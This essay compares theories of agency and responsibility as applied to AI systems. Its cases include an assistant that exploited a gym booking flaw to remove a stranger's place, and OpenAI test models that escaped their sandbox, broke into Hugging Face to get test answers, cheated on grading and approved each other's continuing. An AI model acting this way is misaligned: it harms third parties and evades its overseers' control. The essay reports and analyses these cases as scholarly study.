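| Intentionality | It has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them | Dung does not define one | Unknown: the reports cover what it did, not whether it could assess its reasons |

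Some of Dung's scores now look out of date. He rated ChatGPT low on autonomy because it did nothing until someone typed a prompt, and rated plain language models low on efficacy because they only produced text. Agent software gives tools and accounts to the same kind of model, and can start it on a timer.

Dung intends the account to be neutral about origins, so that either natural selection or a human designer could produce an agent. This contradicts Rehak, who treats externally set intentions as a reason to deny agency. But origins affect the autonomy score. Dung argues that a designer who builds in most of a system's dispositions still controls much of its behaviour. A cat that picks up new preferences during its life therefore scores higher on autonomy than a machine that follows fixed rules.

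Chai and Railton likewise deny that having externally specified goals is part of the idea of agency. They do think that built-in responses, which need less thought and work well in familiar circumstances, leave an agent less able to adapt when circumstances change. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input, and it came up with entirely new moves. However, AlphaZero did not choose winning as its goal. A system can become much more independent in how it pursues a goal even though people set that goal.

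Agents usually have several goals that can conflict, and Shea (2026), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that they also need to trade these off in a fairly stable way. In his example, he holds back from gorging himself at a buffet because his friends would think less of him. If the relative importance of food and friends kept reversing, each action would undo what the last had achieved, however cleverly he planned it. Shea thinks this danger grows as a system's ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex.

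Dennett's approach requires some coherence, because people can predict what a system will do from its goals only if it behaves fairly consistently. Accounts based on a system's internal workings don't include this requirement, so Shea proposes adding mechanisms for coherence as a further dimension of agency.

In the gym example, an agent whose harm weight rose and fell might remove the stranger and later try to put them back. Real models may have this weakness, since Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in one test depended partly on the name of the AI in the scenario. By Shea's standard, priorities that shift with such details would make even a very capable model less of an agent. Shea acknowledges that human priorities shift too, so the difference is one of degree.

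### Goals from evolution and upbringing

People did not choose their most basic goals either. Natural selection gave them hunger and a liking for company, and parents and teachers added many of the rest. If having goals that came from outside ruled out agency, no human would be an agent.

Popa's answer is that natural selection has no purposes. A butterfly's markings only look designed to fool predators, whereas people did design the mental health software to help patients. This separates AI from the products of evolution, but not from children, whose parents often have definite plans for them. Suppose a couple raise their daughter to take over the family bakery, and at thirty she runs it and enjoys the work. Her parents gave her this goal on purpose, partly for their own benefit, but she is still the one acting when she bakes the bread.

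A defender of the argument could reply that the daughter is free to sell the bakery and become a nurse. Chai and Railton describe this independence starting as early as age three or four, when children in a range of cultures begin to resist adult requests that they see as harmful or unfair. They think AI agents will also need some independent judgement, because an agent that always obeyed would be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user. But they note that humans inherit dispositions to get along with others, which upbringing can build on, while AI agents have no such inheritance apart from what they learn from human data.

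The reply about the bakery makes the argument depend on the daughter's ability to examine her goal and give it up, and no longer on the goal having come from her parents.

### Endorsement and manipulation

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that what matters is a person's attitude to their own desires. One drug addict hates his craving and wishes it did not move him to act. Another is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. The same desire moves both, but only the second has the will he wants. The source of the desire plays no part in this account, and Frankfurt saw nothing incoherent in the idea that one person might be responsible for another's free will.

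The baker meets Frankfurt's condition if she is glad to want what she wants. An AI model might say that it endorses its priorities, but the training that gave it those priorities may also have taught it to say so. A similar doubt arises with people, as Formosa and colleagues note, because victims of oppression sometimes endorse the values that keep them oppressed. Philosophers have invented cases of manipulation to find out what is missing when someone endorses their goals but does not seem to control them.

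In one of Alfred Mele's cases, a university dean wants a philosopher called Beth to work as hard as her colleague Ann. The dean hires brainwashers, who implant Ann's values in Beth overnight and remove her competing values. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, approves of her devotion. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous in this part of her life and Beth is not, even though they now value the same things. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to shape her values and left her with values she is practically unable to shed.

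Derk Pereboom tells four versions of a story in which a Professor Plum kills a Ms White for selfish reasons:

- Neuroscientists steer Plum's reasoning by remote control.
- Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly in most situations.
- His family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist.
- Nobody manipulated him, but ordinary physical causes determined everything he did.

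In every version, Plum endorses the desire he acts on. Pereboom holds that Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists are steering him, and that no step from one version to the next makes a relevant difference, so Plum is not responsible in any of them. Some opponents start instead from the conviction that people are responsible in ordinary life, and conclude that Plum is responsible even when he is being steered. Others think one of the steps does matter, because being under another agent's direct control differs from merely having one's actions caused.

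These cases separate three facts about a goal that the argument from external goals tends to run together.

| Case | Where the goal came from | Whether the agent can revise it | Whether someone else still controls the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plum under remote control | Neuroscientists | Not while they steer him | Yes |
| Plum programmed at the start of life | Neuroscientists | To some extent | No |
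| Beth after the brainwashing | The dean's brainwashers | Practically not | No |
| The baker | Her parents | Yes | No |
| Andrew's assistant | Andrew's request and Anthropic's training | It can change its plan, but not normally its training | Partly: people can stop it, change its instructions or replace the model |

Pereboom and Mele ask about responsibility and autonomy, and they mostly take for granted that the manipulated person acts. Mele's Beth writes philosophy papers, and Pereboom's programmed Plum makes and carries out a decision. Agency is in doubt mainly in the version where neuroscientists control Plum remotely, since one might say that they are acting through him. Pereboom rewrote that version in response to this objection. If these cases are a guide, a goal set by someone else may reduce a system's responsibility, but it does not by itself remove the system's agency.

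Unlike an AI model, Beth had her own values before the brainwashers erased them. Another of Mele's cases is closer to training a model from scratch. A goddess, Diana, who can predict everything that will follow, creates a human zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie thinks it over and does it. Philosophers disagree about whether he is responsible, but few would deny that he acted. An AI developer can foresee much less than Diana. Anthropic, for example, presumably never planned for its model to cancel a stranger's place at a gym.

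Continuing control over a system seems to threaten its agency more than the origin of its goals does, and Rehak appeals to such control in pointing out that companies modify systems that fail to serve their purposes. But someone can have the power to intervene without using it. In an example Frankfurt published in 1969, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and is ready to force him if he wavers. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for the act, although he could not have done otherwise. If Frankfurt is right, the example also counts against Rehak's requirement that a different outcome be possible. Andrew could have switched his assistant off, and Anthropic could have withdrawn the model, but neither was directing the assistant when it cancelled the stranger's place.

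### Which premises current systems put in doubt

Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation is hard to maintain. According to Chai and Railton, the layered networks behind current models contain patterns that work like categories and help the models simulate unfamiliar circumstances. Developers now study a model's internal activity to learn what it is computing. Rehak's argument from determinism is also weak, because many philosophers think that people would still act in a deterministic world.

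The requirement of a conscious decision is harder to dismiss. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that existing AI agents have conscious experiences, though they add that researchers understand very little about consciousness. If agency requires consciousness, current systems may well lack agency. But they would lack it regardless of who set their goals, since a system that set its own goals without being conscious would lack agency too.

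Formosa and colleagues describe current AI systems as static and unable to adjust to new contexts, and some of their evidence concerns chatbots such as ChatGPT. That description does not fit the gym assistant, which explored an unfamiliar website, learned what it allowed and changed its approach. The trained model may have stayed the same, so what the assistant learned may have lasted only as long as its notes. Within a single task, though, it adapted to its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, which is most of what they say a bacterium does. Their remaining argument against basic agency is that the bacterium's goal, survival, is its own.

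Popa's premise that an AI system's own goals are only sub-goals of human ones held for everything the gym assistant did. The premise seems weaker for the Anthropic models that disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model. Protecting the other model did not serve anything the user had asked for, and Anthropic trains its models not to behave this way, so people caused this goal without choosing it.

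Still, a goal that nobody chose is not automatically the system's own. A faulty thermostat that heats a house to 30 degrees has not acquired a goal of its own. A goal would more plausibly be a model's own if the model kept to it in many different situations and traded it off consistently against its other goals, which is the kind of unity Shea has in mind. Anthropic's finding that trained character often holds only in narrow contexts suggests that many of these unintended goals would lack that unity.

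The premise that AI systems cannot revise their values has held up better than the others. Models can reject a goal assigned to them, as one did in Anthropic's blackmail test when it accepted being shut down. But that model judged the goal by standards it had acquired in training, and it did not change those standards.

Some agent software lets a model edit the file that holds its standing instructions, which gives it a limited way to make lasting changes to its own priorities. Suppose an assistant concluded that it was giving too little weight to strangers, rewrote the file, and then kept to the new priority when its user pressed it to get him into a full class. Its owner could restore the old file, just as a baker's parents could try to talk her out of becoming a nurse. It would still be hard to maintain that this assistant merely weighs options against criteria that other people have imposed.

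## Agency as a relation between people and software

Andrew's assistant could take a stranger off the gym's waiting list only because the booking site allowed it and Andrew had given the assistant access to his account. Some sociologists and anthropologists conclude from cases like this that agency lies in relations among people, software and other things, not in the assistant itself. They disagree about which relations matter.

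### Actors, practices and licences

The most permissive account is actor-network theory, developed by the sociologist Bruno Latour and others. It treats anything that makes a difference to what happens as an actor. Latour complained that if action is limited to people with intentions, it is hard to see how a hammer, a door closer or a cat could act. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) explains that his definition lets researchers study agency by observation, without first deciding which things have minds.

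The theory resembles causal agency, but it also explains where the capacity to act comes from. A thing can act because of its connections to other things, and it loses that capacity when the connections fail. A hotel key card, for example, opens a door only while the lock has power and the hotel's records list the guest. Latour also distinguished intermediaries, which pass on whatever they receive unchanged, from mediators, which transform it. The cable that carried Andrew's request was an intermediary, while the assistant was a mediator because it turned his request to move up a list into the cancellation of somebody else's place.

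*Human–machine autonomies* (Weber and Suchman, 2016) examines how people come to see a machine as separate from its makers and users. It focuses on weapons that identify targets and fire without deliberate human intervention, which Weber and Suchman oppose. In their view, autonomy is an effect of how people talk about, build and use machines, rather than a capacity inside the weapon. Some of these practices join humans and machines together, while others separate them. A US Department of Defense plan, for instance, described autonomous systems as "self-directed toward a goal". That description treats the weapon as separate and leaves out the people who choose its targeting criteria and decide to launch it.

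*Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016), a briefing for a United Nations meeting on such weapons, argues that different arrangements of people and technology make different actions possible, so governments should ask whether a given arrangement leaves people able to take responsibility. Suchman also argued that a machine can direct itself only if its designers specify unambiguously when it should do what. That argument has dated, since nobody specified when Andrew's assistant should cancel a booking. Her point about arrangements still holds, because an assistant that improvises still needs an account to log in to.

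Suchman's *Agencies in Technology Design* gives a medical example of this idea. During an operation, the work of sustaining a patient's vital functions passes gradually from the patient to anaesthetists, machines and routines, and afterwards it passes back. At the midpoint, none of these keeps the patient alive by itself.

*The Matrix of AI Agency* (Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski, 2024) describes agency as a social status. In this account, an agent is something that other people have licensed to act, and they grant and monitor that licence through their everyday dealings with it. The theory sorts agents by the abilities that people attribute to them and by their relative power in social networks. One can therefore ask who treats a given system as an agent, and under what conditions they stop. In an experiment with ChatGPT by Anicker and Flaßhoff, some participants regarded the chatbot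 as an agent and others did not.

### Co-agency and the smart wristband

In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, the sociologist Kropp and the child psychiatrist Renner (2026) use "co-agency" to mean action that people and machines produce together. They illustrate their theory with the case of a boy called Noah. The case is a composite drawn from two research projects about sensors in psychotherapy, so it does not test the theory.

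Noah was at kindergarten when the pandemic reached Germany in 2020. His mother was pregnant, so the family taught him to wash his hands after going out and before meals. He did it so conscientiously that it became automatic. Two years later it was a compulsion, and eventually he insisted that his father use a different sink. After three more years he finally began therapy, and the family was offered a wristband to try that measures skin conductance and variations in heart rate. When his stress rises, the wristband gives him a gentle impulse, cueing him to use the mental techniques he has learned for resisting the urge to wash.

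Noah washes automatically, and the wristband prompts him to deliberate, contrary to the common assumption that humans act deliberately and machines automatically. Kropp and Renner criticise Johnson and Verdicchio's triadic account for overlooking how often people act automatically. The wristband may also adjust its thresholds as it collects data, in ways that neither Noah nor his therapists can follow.

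The participants' goals change as well. The family learns from the timing of the impulses which situations upset Noah. They might start avoiding those situations, which would make the house calmer but strengthen his anxiety, and the therapists would have to respond. If the trial went well, such devices would probably spread quickly because therapy places are scarce, and billing rules and parents' expectations would change to fit them.

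Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility belongs to no single part of this network, and they warn that everyone may assume somebody else is taking care of it. But they also write that certain actors authorise the use of AI, "and none of those actors is AI itself", and that the decisive moment is an organisation's decision to adopt it. The second claim is more convincing, and it undermines the first. Suppose the wristband's thresholds suit adults because data on children are limited, so it keeps interrupting Noah when he is calm. He cannot discover the error, but the researchers who set the thresholds can. The network helps explain why the error went unnoticed, but it does not show that no one was responsible for checking. Some of Kropp and Renner's own guidelines assign specific tasks. For example, therapists must remain able to judge a patient's progress without the sensor data, much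 as pilots practise landing without the autopilot.

The four accounts would treat the gym case differently.

| Account | Is Andrew's assistant an agent? | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-network theory | Yes, and so is the booking site | Everything that altered the outcome |
| Weber and Suchman | Not by itself | How people came to describe it as acting alone, and whether anyone could have stepped in |
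| Anicker and colleagues | Only so far as others license it to act | Whether anyone entitled to decide had accepted software that changes bookings |
| Kropp and Renner | Only together with Andrew and the systems around them | How his reliance and its methods shaped each other over repeated bookings |

### Timaite and Castelle's reading of AI research

Timaite and Castelle asked what AI researchers have meant by agency since the mid-1990s. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent" and "language agent" and read the most cited results. They then followed citations back to the works each definition came from and forward to the works that used it. From these they picked a few definitions that seemed typical, without trying to cover the whole field.

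To compare the definitions, Timaite and Castelle used a scheme from linguistic anthropology that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility consists of controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can evaluate the behaviour and ask for reasons, that the agent can be entitled to act, and that it can be obliged to. They also noted whether each definition placed agency in an individual or spread it across several parties.

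They present six definitions from 1993 to 1997, including the one in Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. All six include control and composition. Five treat agency as a property of an individual and leave out anticipation and accountability. The sixth is by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of several interacting agents. He thought that an agent must anticipate what others will do and might owe another agent a favour in return for help. His definition still leaves out evaluation and entitlement.

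Timaite and Castelle infer that the field's concept of agency is incoherent, but their comparison supports a weaker conclusion. Their scheme builds accountability into agency from the start, so a definition without it was bound to fail. Engineers in the 1990s were trying to distinguish programs that cope with a changing environment from those that do not, which did not require them to say who owes whom an explanation. The omission matters more now that companies sell agents that spend other people's money.

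Timaite and Castelle then turn to recent papers, which they discuss more selectively, and reject the common claim that AI systems have "increasing agency". One of their reasons comes from the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency is not a measurable quantity. If agency depends on how people treat a system in a particular setting, the model does not contain an amount of it that grows with each release. This argument depends on accepting Timaite and Castelle's definition. People who disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent may still be responding to something in the chatbot.

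They also criticise experiments on whether models deceive people. In some of these, researchers give a model a goal that requires deception, then report that it reasoned deceptively. Timaite and Castelle argue that the researchers had already treated the model as an agent, with instructions to follow and a goal to defend, before the experiment began. This is a fair objection to such experiments, but it does not explain the messages about exploits that OpenAI's agents left one another.

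The remaining reason concerns motive. If the public believes that a product acts by itself, its maker may be able to blame the product when something goes wrong, which Timaite and Castelle call "agency washing". They show that companies would gain from this, but not that companies use the word for that purpose or that the tactic works.

Timaite and Castelle expect talk of AI agency to make sense once people consistently hold such systems to account or the law requires it. To tell whether this has happened, they suggest asking whether a user would praise or blame the agent, whether it could truly answer for what it did, and whether anyone would give it a present and expect one back. The second test is difficult because a model's explanation after the fact may not match what produced its behaviour. They thought such questions would sound absurd to many users, and predicted that 2025 would not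 be "the year of the AI agent".

### Agency by degrees

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), one of the papers that Timaite and Castelle criticise, identifies four characteristics that increase agency, especially in combination, but does not define agency itself. Three resemble dimensions in Dung's account: goal-directedness, long-term planning, and directness of impact (how far a system's actions affect the world without a person intervening). The fourth is underspecification, the extent to which people can give the system a goal without saying how to reach it.

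Chan and colleagues compare two ways of writing a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the summary. A more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic. A factory robot has no agency in this sense, even if it runs for months without an operator, because it repeats fixed movements and affects only what it is making.

They chose the word "agency" partly to counter the view, which they attribute to Johnson and Verdicchio among others, that designers control what their systems do. But they deny that a system's agency transfers any responsibility to it. They compare developers to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee harms someone. The comparison suggests that greater agency could even increase a developer's responsibility, since hiring someone to work unsupervised requires more care than hiring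 someone to follow a script.

Two of the four characteristics describe the system's relationship with people as much as the system itself. OpenAI could make its shopping agent more agentic without changing the model, by no longer requiring users to approve each purchase. Chan and colleagues' view is therefore closer to the relational accounts than Timaite and Castelle suggest. The two papers differ mainly on whether an agent must also be accountable.

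### Whether the relational view hides human power

The sociologist Monica Casper warned in 1994 that attributing agency to nonhuman things might deflect attention from human power and accountability. For example, the headline saying that an AI agent hacked a gym's website is accurate, but it leaves out the people who made the agent and those who supplied a booking system without a basic check. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses the term "ethics sink" for cases where people mistakenly credit something with moral agency and so fail to notice that nobody suitable is answering for the harm.

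Defenders of relational accounts reply that tracing a network brings more people into view. *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model* (2025) argues that a relational approach reveals the workers and large technology companies behind a chatbot, whom people miss if they think only about its user. Suchman describes a study of keyhole surgery in which nurses did much of the work of getting the cameras and monitors to function together, though few people would have called them designers. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an account that mentions only humans also misses how organisations exercise authority once they have built decision-making power into a system. Chan and colleagues add that people who rule out AI agency in advance will not notice when they are giving up their own.

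The reply is sound, but a longer list of actors does not rank them. At the gym, the missing check and the company that sold the booking system both made a difference, but only the company can explain the flaw, fix it or pay. An actor-network description needs additional facts about who authorised the arrangement and who could have changed it.

Merely calling software an agent may shift less blame than critics fear. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents tended to hold the developers morally responsible. But answers about fiction are weak evidence of what people would say after losing money to a real product.

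### Whether attribution makes agency a matter of opinion

If a system is an agent because people treat it as one, a company could apparently create an agent through successful advertising. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* raises a similar worry that, on such a view, a system's moral status might depend on a company's marketing budget.

Agency can depend on social recognition without depending on any one person's opinion. A doctor's licence exists only because people recognise it, but a patient who mistakes the hospital porter for a doctor is still wrong. Anicker and colleagues make the corresponding point about agency, writing that "not all entities can grant agency". California, for example, has allowed self-driving cars to operate within limits and has also withdrawn such permission. A car that loses its permit can steer as well as before, but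 it is no longer allowed to carry passengers.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a stricter, hypothetical scheme for AI agents. A registrar would check who created an agent and require another party to accept the duty of monitoring it. An agent without such supervision could not legally make transactions. Under that scheme, an official record would determine whether Andrew's assistant was licensed to change bookings, regardless of what Andrew or the gym believed.

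This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it also shows that attribution alone can't fully explain agency. California could license a car that brakes too late. The licence would be valid, but granting it would be unwise because of what the car can and cannot do, which does not depend on the licence.

### Why some software plans better

Suppose that two models receive Andrew's request, with the same agent software, account and booking site. One finds the flaw and the other waits its turn. Since everything else is identical, the difference must come from the models. Such differences matter a great deal in practice. Chai and Railton point out that people can delegate a journey to a driverless taxi only because the car works out the steps itself, so passengers don't have to specify every action.

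A relational account can accept all this. The anthropological scheme that Timaite and Castelle use already includes the ability to compose behaviour to achieve something, which can belong to one individual or to several working together. Planning would then be a real capacity of the software, but agency would also require that others hold somebody or something to account for its use. Relational theories can also treat agency as a matter of degree. *Extended Creativity* (2025) reports one such account, in which agency emerges from networks of people, algorithms and infrastructure.

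But this reply conflicts with Timaite and Castelle's claim that talk of "increasing agency" is nonsensical. If composing and anticipating are parts of agency, and one model does both better than another, then part of what they call agency can increase, so their claim is too strong. They would do better to say that improved planning does not give a system the standing of an agent.

### What each theory asks of AI

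*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) examines the practical consequences of two theories of human agency. In the theory Dai calls mechanistic, which comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit, an agent represents how things are, has motivations about how they should be, and acts to close the difference. A simple robot fits this definition, and a language model plausibly does too. Researchers who assume this theory tend to test a model's moral judgement by giving it dilemmas, such as whether to drop a cinder block on a teenager to prevent an explosion, and comparing its answers with people's. If the answers are poor, the natural remedy is more data. Dai objects that the ideal result would be a simulation of a perfectly ethical person, and no such person exists.

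The mechanistic theory also includes a test for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. Dai doubted that language models had enough control, because writing that an action is better is not the same as taking it. That doubt has weakened now that models can also take actions, such as cancelling bookings. Dai's other doubt, about how to hold a model responsible, remains. Holding someone responsible involves a penalty or other response meant to change their future behaviour. For a model, the only obvious response is to improve it, which requires people to agree first on what it should have done.

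Dai calls the other theory volitional and takes it from the philosopher Charles Taylor. For Taylor, human agents choose partly according to what kind of person they want to become, and their purposes are originally their own. A payroll program calculates wages only because people use it for that, and if someone used it to work out the digits of pi, it would be calculating pi. On this theory AI is not an agent, however capable it becomes. Dai proposes studying it as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims made decisions.

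Treating agency as a relation between people and software changes what an investigator looks for. When translation software replaced human translators in some asylum cases, it made serious errors. An investigator could measure the software's accuracy, but Dai would also ask who decided to replace the translators and whether asylum seekers could have any power over that decision. Similarly, testing whether Claude knows that it is wrong to take a stranger's place would not show who decided to open the gym's booking system to software agents, or whether the other members had any say.

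## Tracing responsibility through users, designers and artifacts

Knowing who decided to use a system does not explain how that decision led to a particular harm. The account that Johnson and Verdicchio call triadic agency offers a way to connect the two. It finds three roles in whatever people achieve with technology:

1. The commissioning user wants to reach a goal and delegates it to a designer.
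2. The designer accepts the task and creates an artifact to reach the goal.
3. The artifact supplies causal power that the people need to reach it.

Users, designers and artifacts are all part of the agency that produces an outcome, but only the users and designers contribute intentions. The user who commissions an artifact may not be the one who operates it. When a city orders a ticket machine for its trams, for example, the city is the commissioning user and the passengers are the end users.

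An actor-network account would include many more contributors. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that nature and ideas also shape events, but they focus on users and designers because they want to know who should answer for the result.

### The Volkswagen emissions fraud

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that used the car's sensors to detect an emissions test. During a test, the software switched on equipment that reduced emissions. In ordinary driving it switched the equipment off, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

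In the triadic account, top managers were the commissioning users because they wanted a car that met the EPA's standards and certain performance targets. The engineers were the designers, and the defeat device was the artifact. According to the managers, the engineers realised that the engines would never pass without expensive improvements, did not want to bring their superiors bad news, and added the device on their own.

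Even if that is true, it does not clear the managers, who set both goals. Johnson and Verdicchio also hold them responsible for a culture in which engineers were afraid to admit that the goals could not be met. An investigator who looked only for people who intended to break the law might stop at the engineers, but one who looked for the commissioning user would also find the managers, who left the engineers to work out which goal to sacrifice.

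The software also affected what the engineers intended, since they could hardly have planned this fraud if no program could tell a test from a normal drive. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore think that an investigator has to study how people's intentions and an artifact's causal power interact, not just list each one. They know of nobody who suggested that the defeat device itself was responsible for the fraud.

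### An AI in place of the engineers

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device themselves, so their intentions led directly to what it did. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a future Volkswagen that has replaced these engineers with an advanced AI that can design software. The managers tell the AI to get the car through the EPA's test without making it more expensive. The AI reports that it has succeeded, and the car passes easily. The EPA later discovers that the AI came up with essentially the same trick.

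In this story, no person planned a defeat device. The AI is now the designer, but Johnson and Verdicchio hold that it has only causal agency and so can be neither malicious nor negligent. That leaves the managers as the only part of the triad with intentions, so only they can be responsible. Depending on the details, they might be morally at fault, negligent, or strictly liable (liable without fault).

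The managers do not necessarily bear all the responsibility, however. Johnson and Verdicchio ask what they were thinking when they handed their goal to the AI, and this question leads back to an earlier triad, the one that created the AI. The managers commissioned that work too, human software engineers were the designers, and the artifacts were the tools they used. An investigator now has two groups of people to ask about:

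- Did the managers order an AI that would solve problems whether or not its solutions were legal?
- Did they order one that would do only what was legal, and did the engineers disregard this?
- Did the engineers negligently fail to ask whether anyone would use the AI where legal requirements applied?

Johnson and Verdicchio leave the case undecided because they aim to show where investigators should look. Their questions concern the precautions people took, because nobody chose the cheating itself. The third question suits an AI that engineers build for one customer. A company that sells a general-purpose model already knows its customers will use it where laws apply, so it would have to ask what limits the model needs for uses nobody has described yet.

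### Why responsibility stays with people

Johnson and Verdicchio assign responsibility only to humans because only humans have intentions and because responsibility exists to motivate people, but they do not clearly separate these two reasons. They write that blaming the AI would "do no good".

Johnson and Verdicchio apply the same reasoning to an extreme case, a superintelligence that sets its own goals, designs the means and carries them out. It would fill all three roles in the triad of user, designer and artifact. An investigator would then have to go back through earlier triads to find one that included people, who might have been negligent in delegating goals to AI without adequate boundaries. Johnson and Verdicchio admit that this distance could make responsibility difficult to assign, but they do not think it would ever be impossible.

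### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

A case similar to the hypothetical Volkswagen one occurred in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know which model the agents ran on, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

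Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their ability to exploit security flaws, and the models had left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's solutions. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

The triadic account applies to this incident in much the same way as to the hypothetical Volkswagen.

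| Case | Commissioning user | Designer | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, 2015 | Top managers | Engineers | Defeat device |
| Hypothetical Volkswagen | Top managers | Advanced AI | Defeat device |
| Creation of that AI | Top managers | Software engineers | Their hardware and software tools |
| OpenAI's test | OpenAI | The models, which devised the intrusion | The programs they wrote and ran |
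| Creation of those models | OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers | Training software, tasks and rewards |

The two cases differ in what the commissioning user wanted. Volkswagen's managers wanted the car to pass the test, and the defeat device made it pass. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, and stolen answers would have spoiled the measurement. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's fuller account from August, the intrusion did not even raise the models' scores. Most of the agents already had the right answers, also obtained by cheating, but wrongly believed that the grading software would check how they had found them. They were pursuing a good test result, which was only a proxy for what OpenAI wanted.

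OpenAI set the goal by choosing the test and giving the models their tasks, some of which may have been impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. Like Volkswagen's managers, the company had set a target that may have been impossible to meet by permitted means. It now trains its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task appears broken or impossible.

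OpenAI ran the isolated environment. To see the models' full abilities, it left out safeguards that it uses in its public products. It later tested some of these safeguards and found that ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring the reasoning that its agents write out, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI concludes that the system, in its current form, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

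The models' training raises a further problem. Complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat in the later test. OpenAI's rewards helped to produce such a model even though nobody asked for one.

Hugging Face found that the agents had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and advised its users to change their access tokens. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

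Hugging Face, the victim, apologised to its users for any disruption. OpenAI acknowledged in July that its models had caused the incident and promised better protections. In August it added that the incident "should never have occurred" and that its own handling of early warnings had contributed. OpenAI thus accepted causal responsibility and a duty to prevent a repetition, and came close to admitting fault, but it did not accept liability in either statement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not sue. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he asked OpenAI to release records of what its agents had done and to provide $100 million of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build defences.

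In its August account, OpenAI also describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, says that the system "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to the writer Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as a civilisation, arguing that it distracts from human failures at OpenAI. Shea-Blymyer and Olson are answering different questions, which the triad of user, designer and artifact separates. The models devised the intrusion, which puts them in the designer's role, while OpenAI chose the test and the conditions under which they worked.

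### Whether the account depends on what computers can intend

Johnson and Verdicchio deny that AI has intentions because they think computation and intention are different kinds of thing. But they concede that they have no decisive evidence against computationalism, the view that a computational process could be the same as a human mental state. They add that people who predict AI with intentions have no evidence for their view either. A lack of evidence on both sides does not establish that an advanced AI has only causal agency.

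The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems are a concrete case for asking whether software can have intentions. OpenAI quotes one agent's written reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but would serve the goal. Another agent stopped because the task did not call for harming real infrastructure, then continued after a fellow agent approved. Some agents refused to take part. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued OpenAI in September, alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered without permission (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Johnson and Verdicchio would have to treat "knowingly" as a metaphor. They could point out that an agent's written reasoning may not be what produced its behaviour, but that is also a doubt about the evidence, and it leaves open whether the agents had intentions.

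Only part of the account depends on whether AI agents can have intentions. If they can, the first reason for never blaming them fails, but Johnson and Verdicchio say that responsibility would still follow the human steps.

Their second reason, that responsibility motivates people, does not depend on a theory of mind, and it could also apply to AI if holding an AI system responsible reliably improved its conduct. For now, OpenAI can change its models by retraining them, without blaming them. Responsibility therefore does more good when it falls on the people who decide how to train and test the models. This conclusion depends on how developers currently control AI, and would still hold even if someone proved that computers can have intentions.

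The claim that an AI cannot be negligent also needs clarifying, since people can be negligent without intending anything by it. Johnson and Verdicchio presumably mean that only someone capable of acting intentionally can fail to take the care they owe. If so, this claim also depends on whether computers can have intentions.

### Where tracing back ends

The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* concludes, much as Johnson and Verdicchio do, that layers of automation can obscure the human decision at the start of the chain but cannot erase it. This is true of every AI agent so far, because people built either the agent or the system that built it. But the people at the start of the chain may have done nothing wrong.

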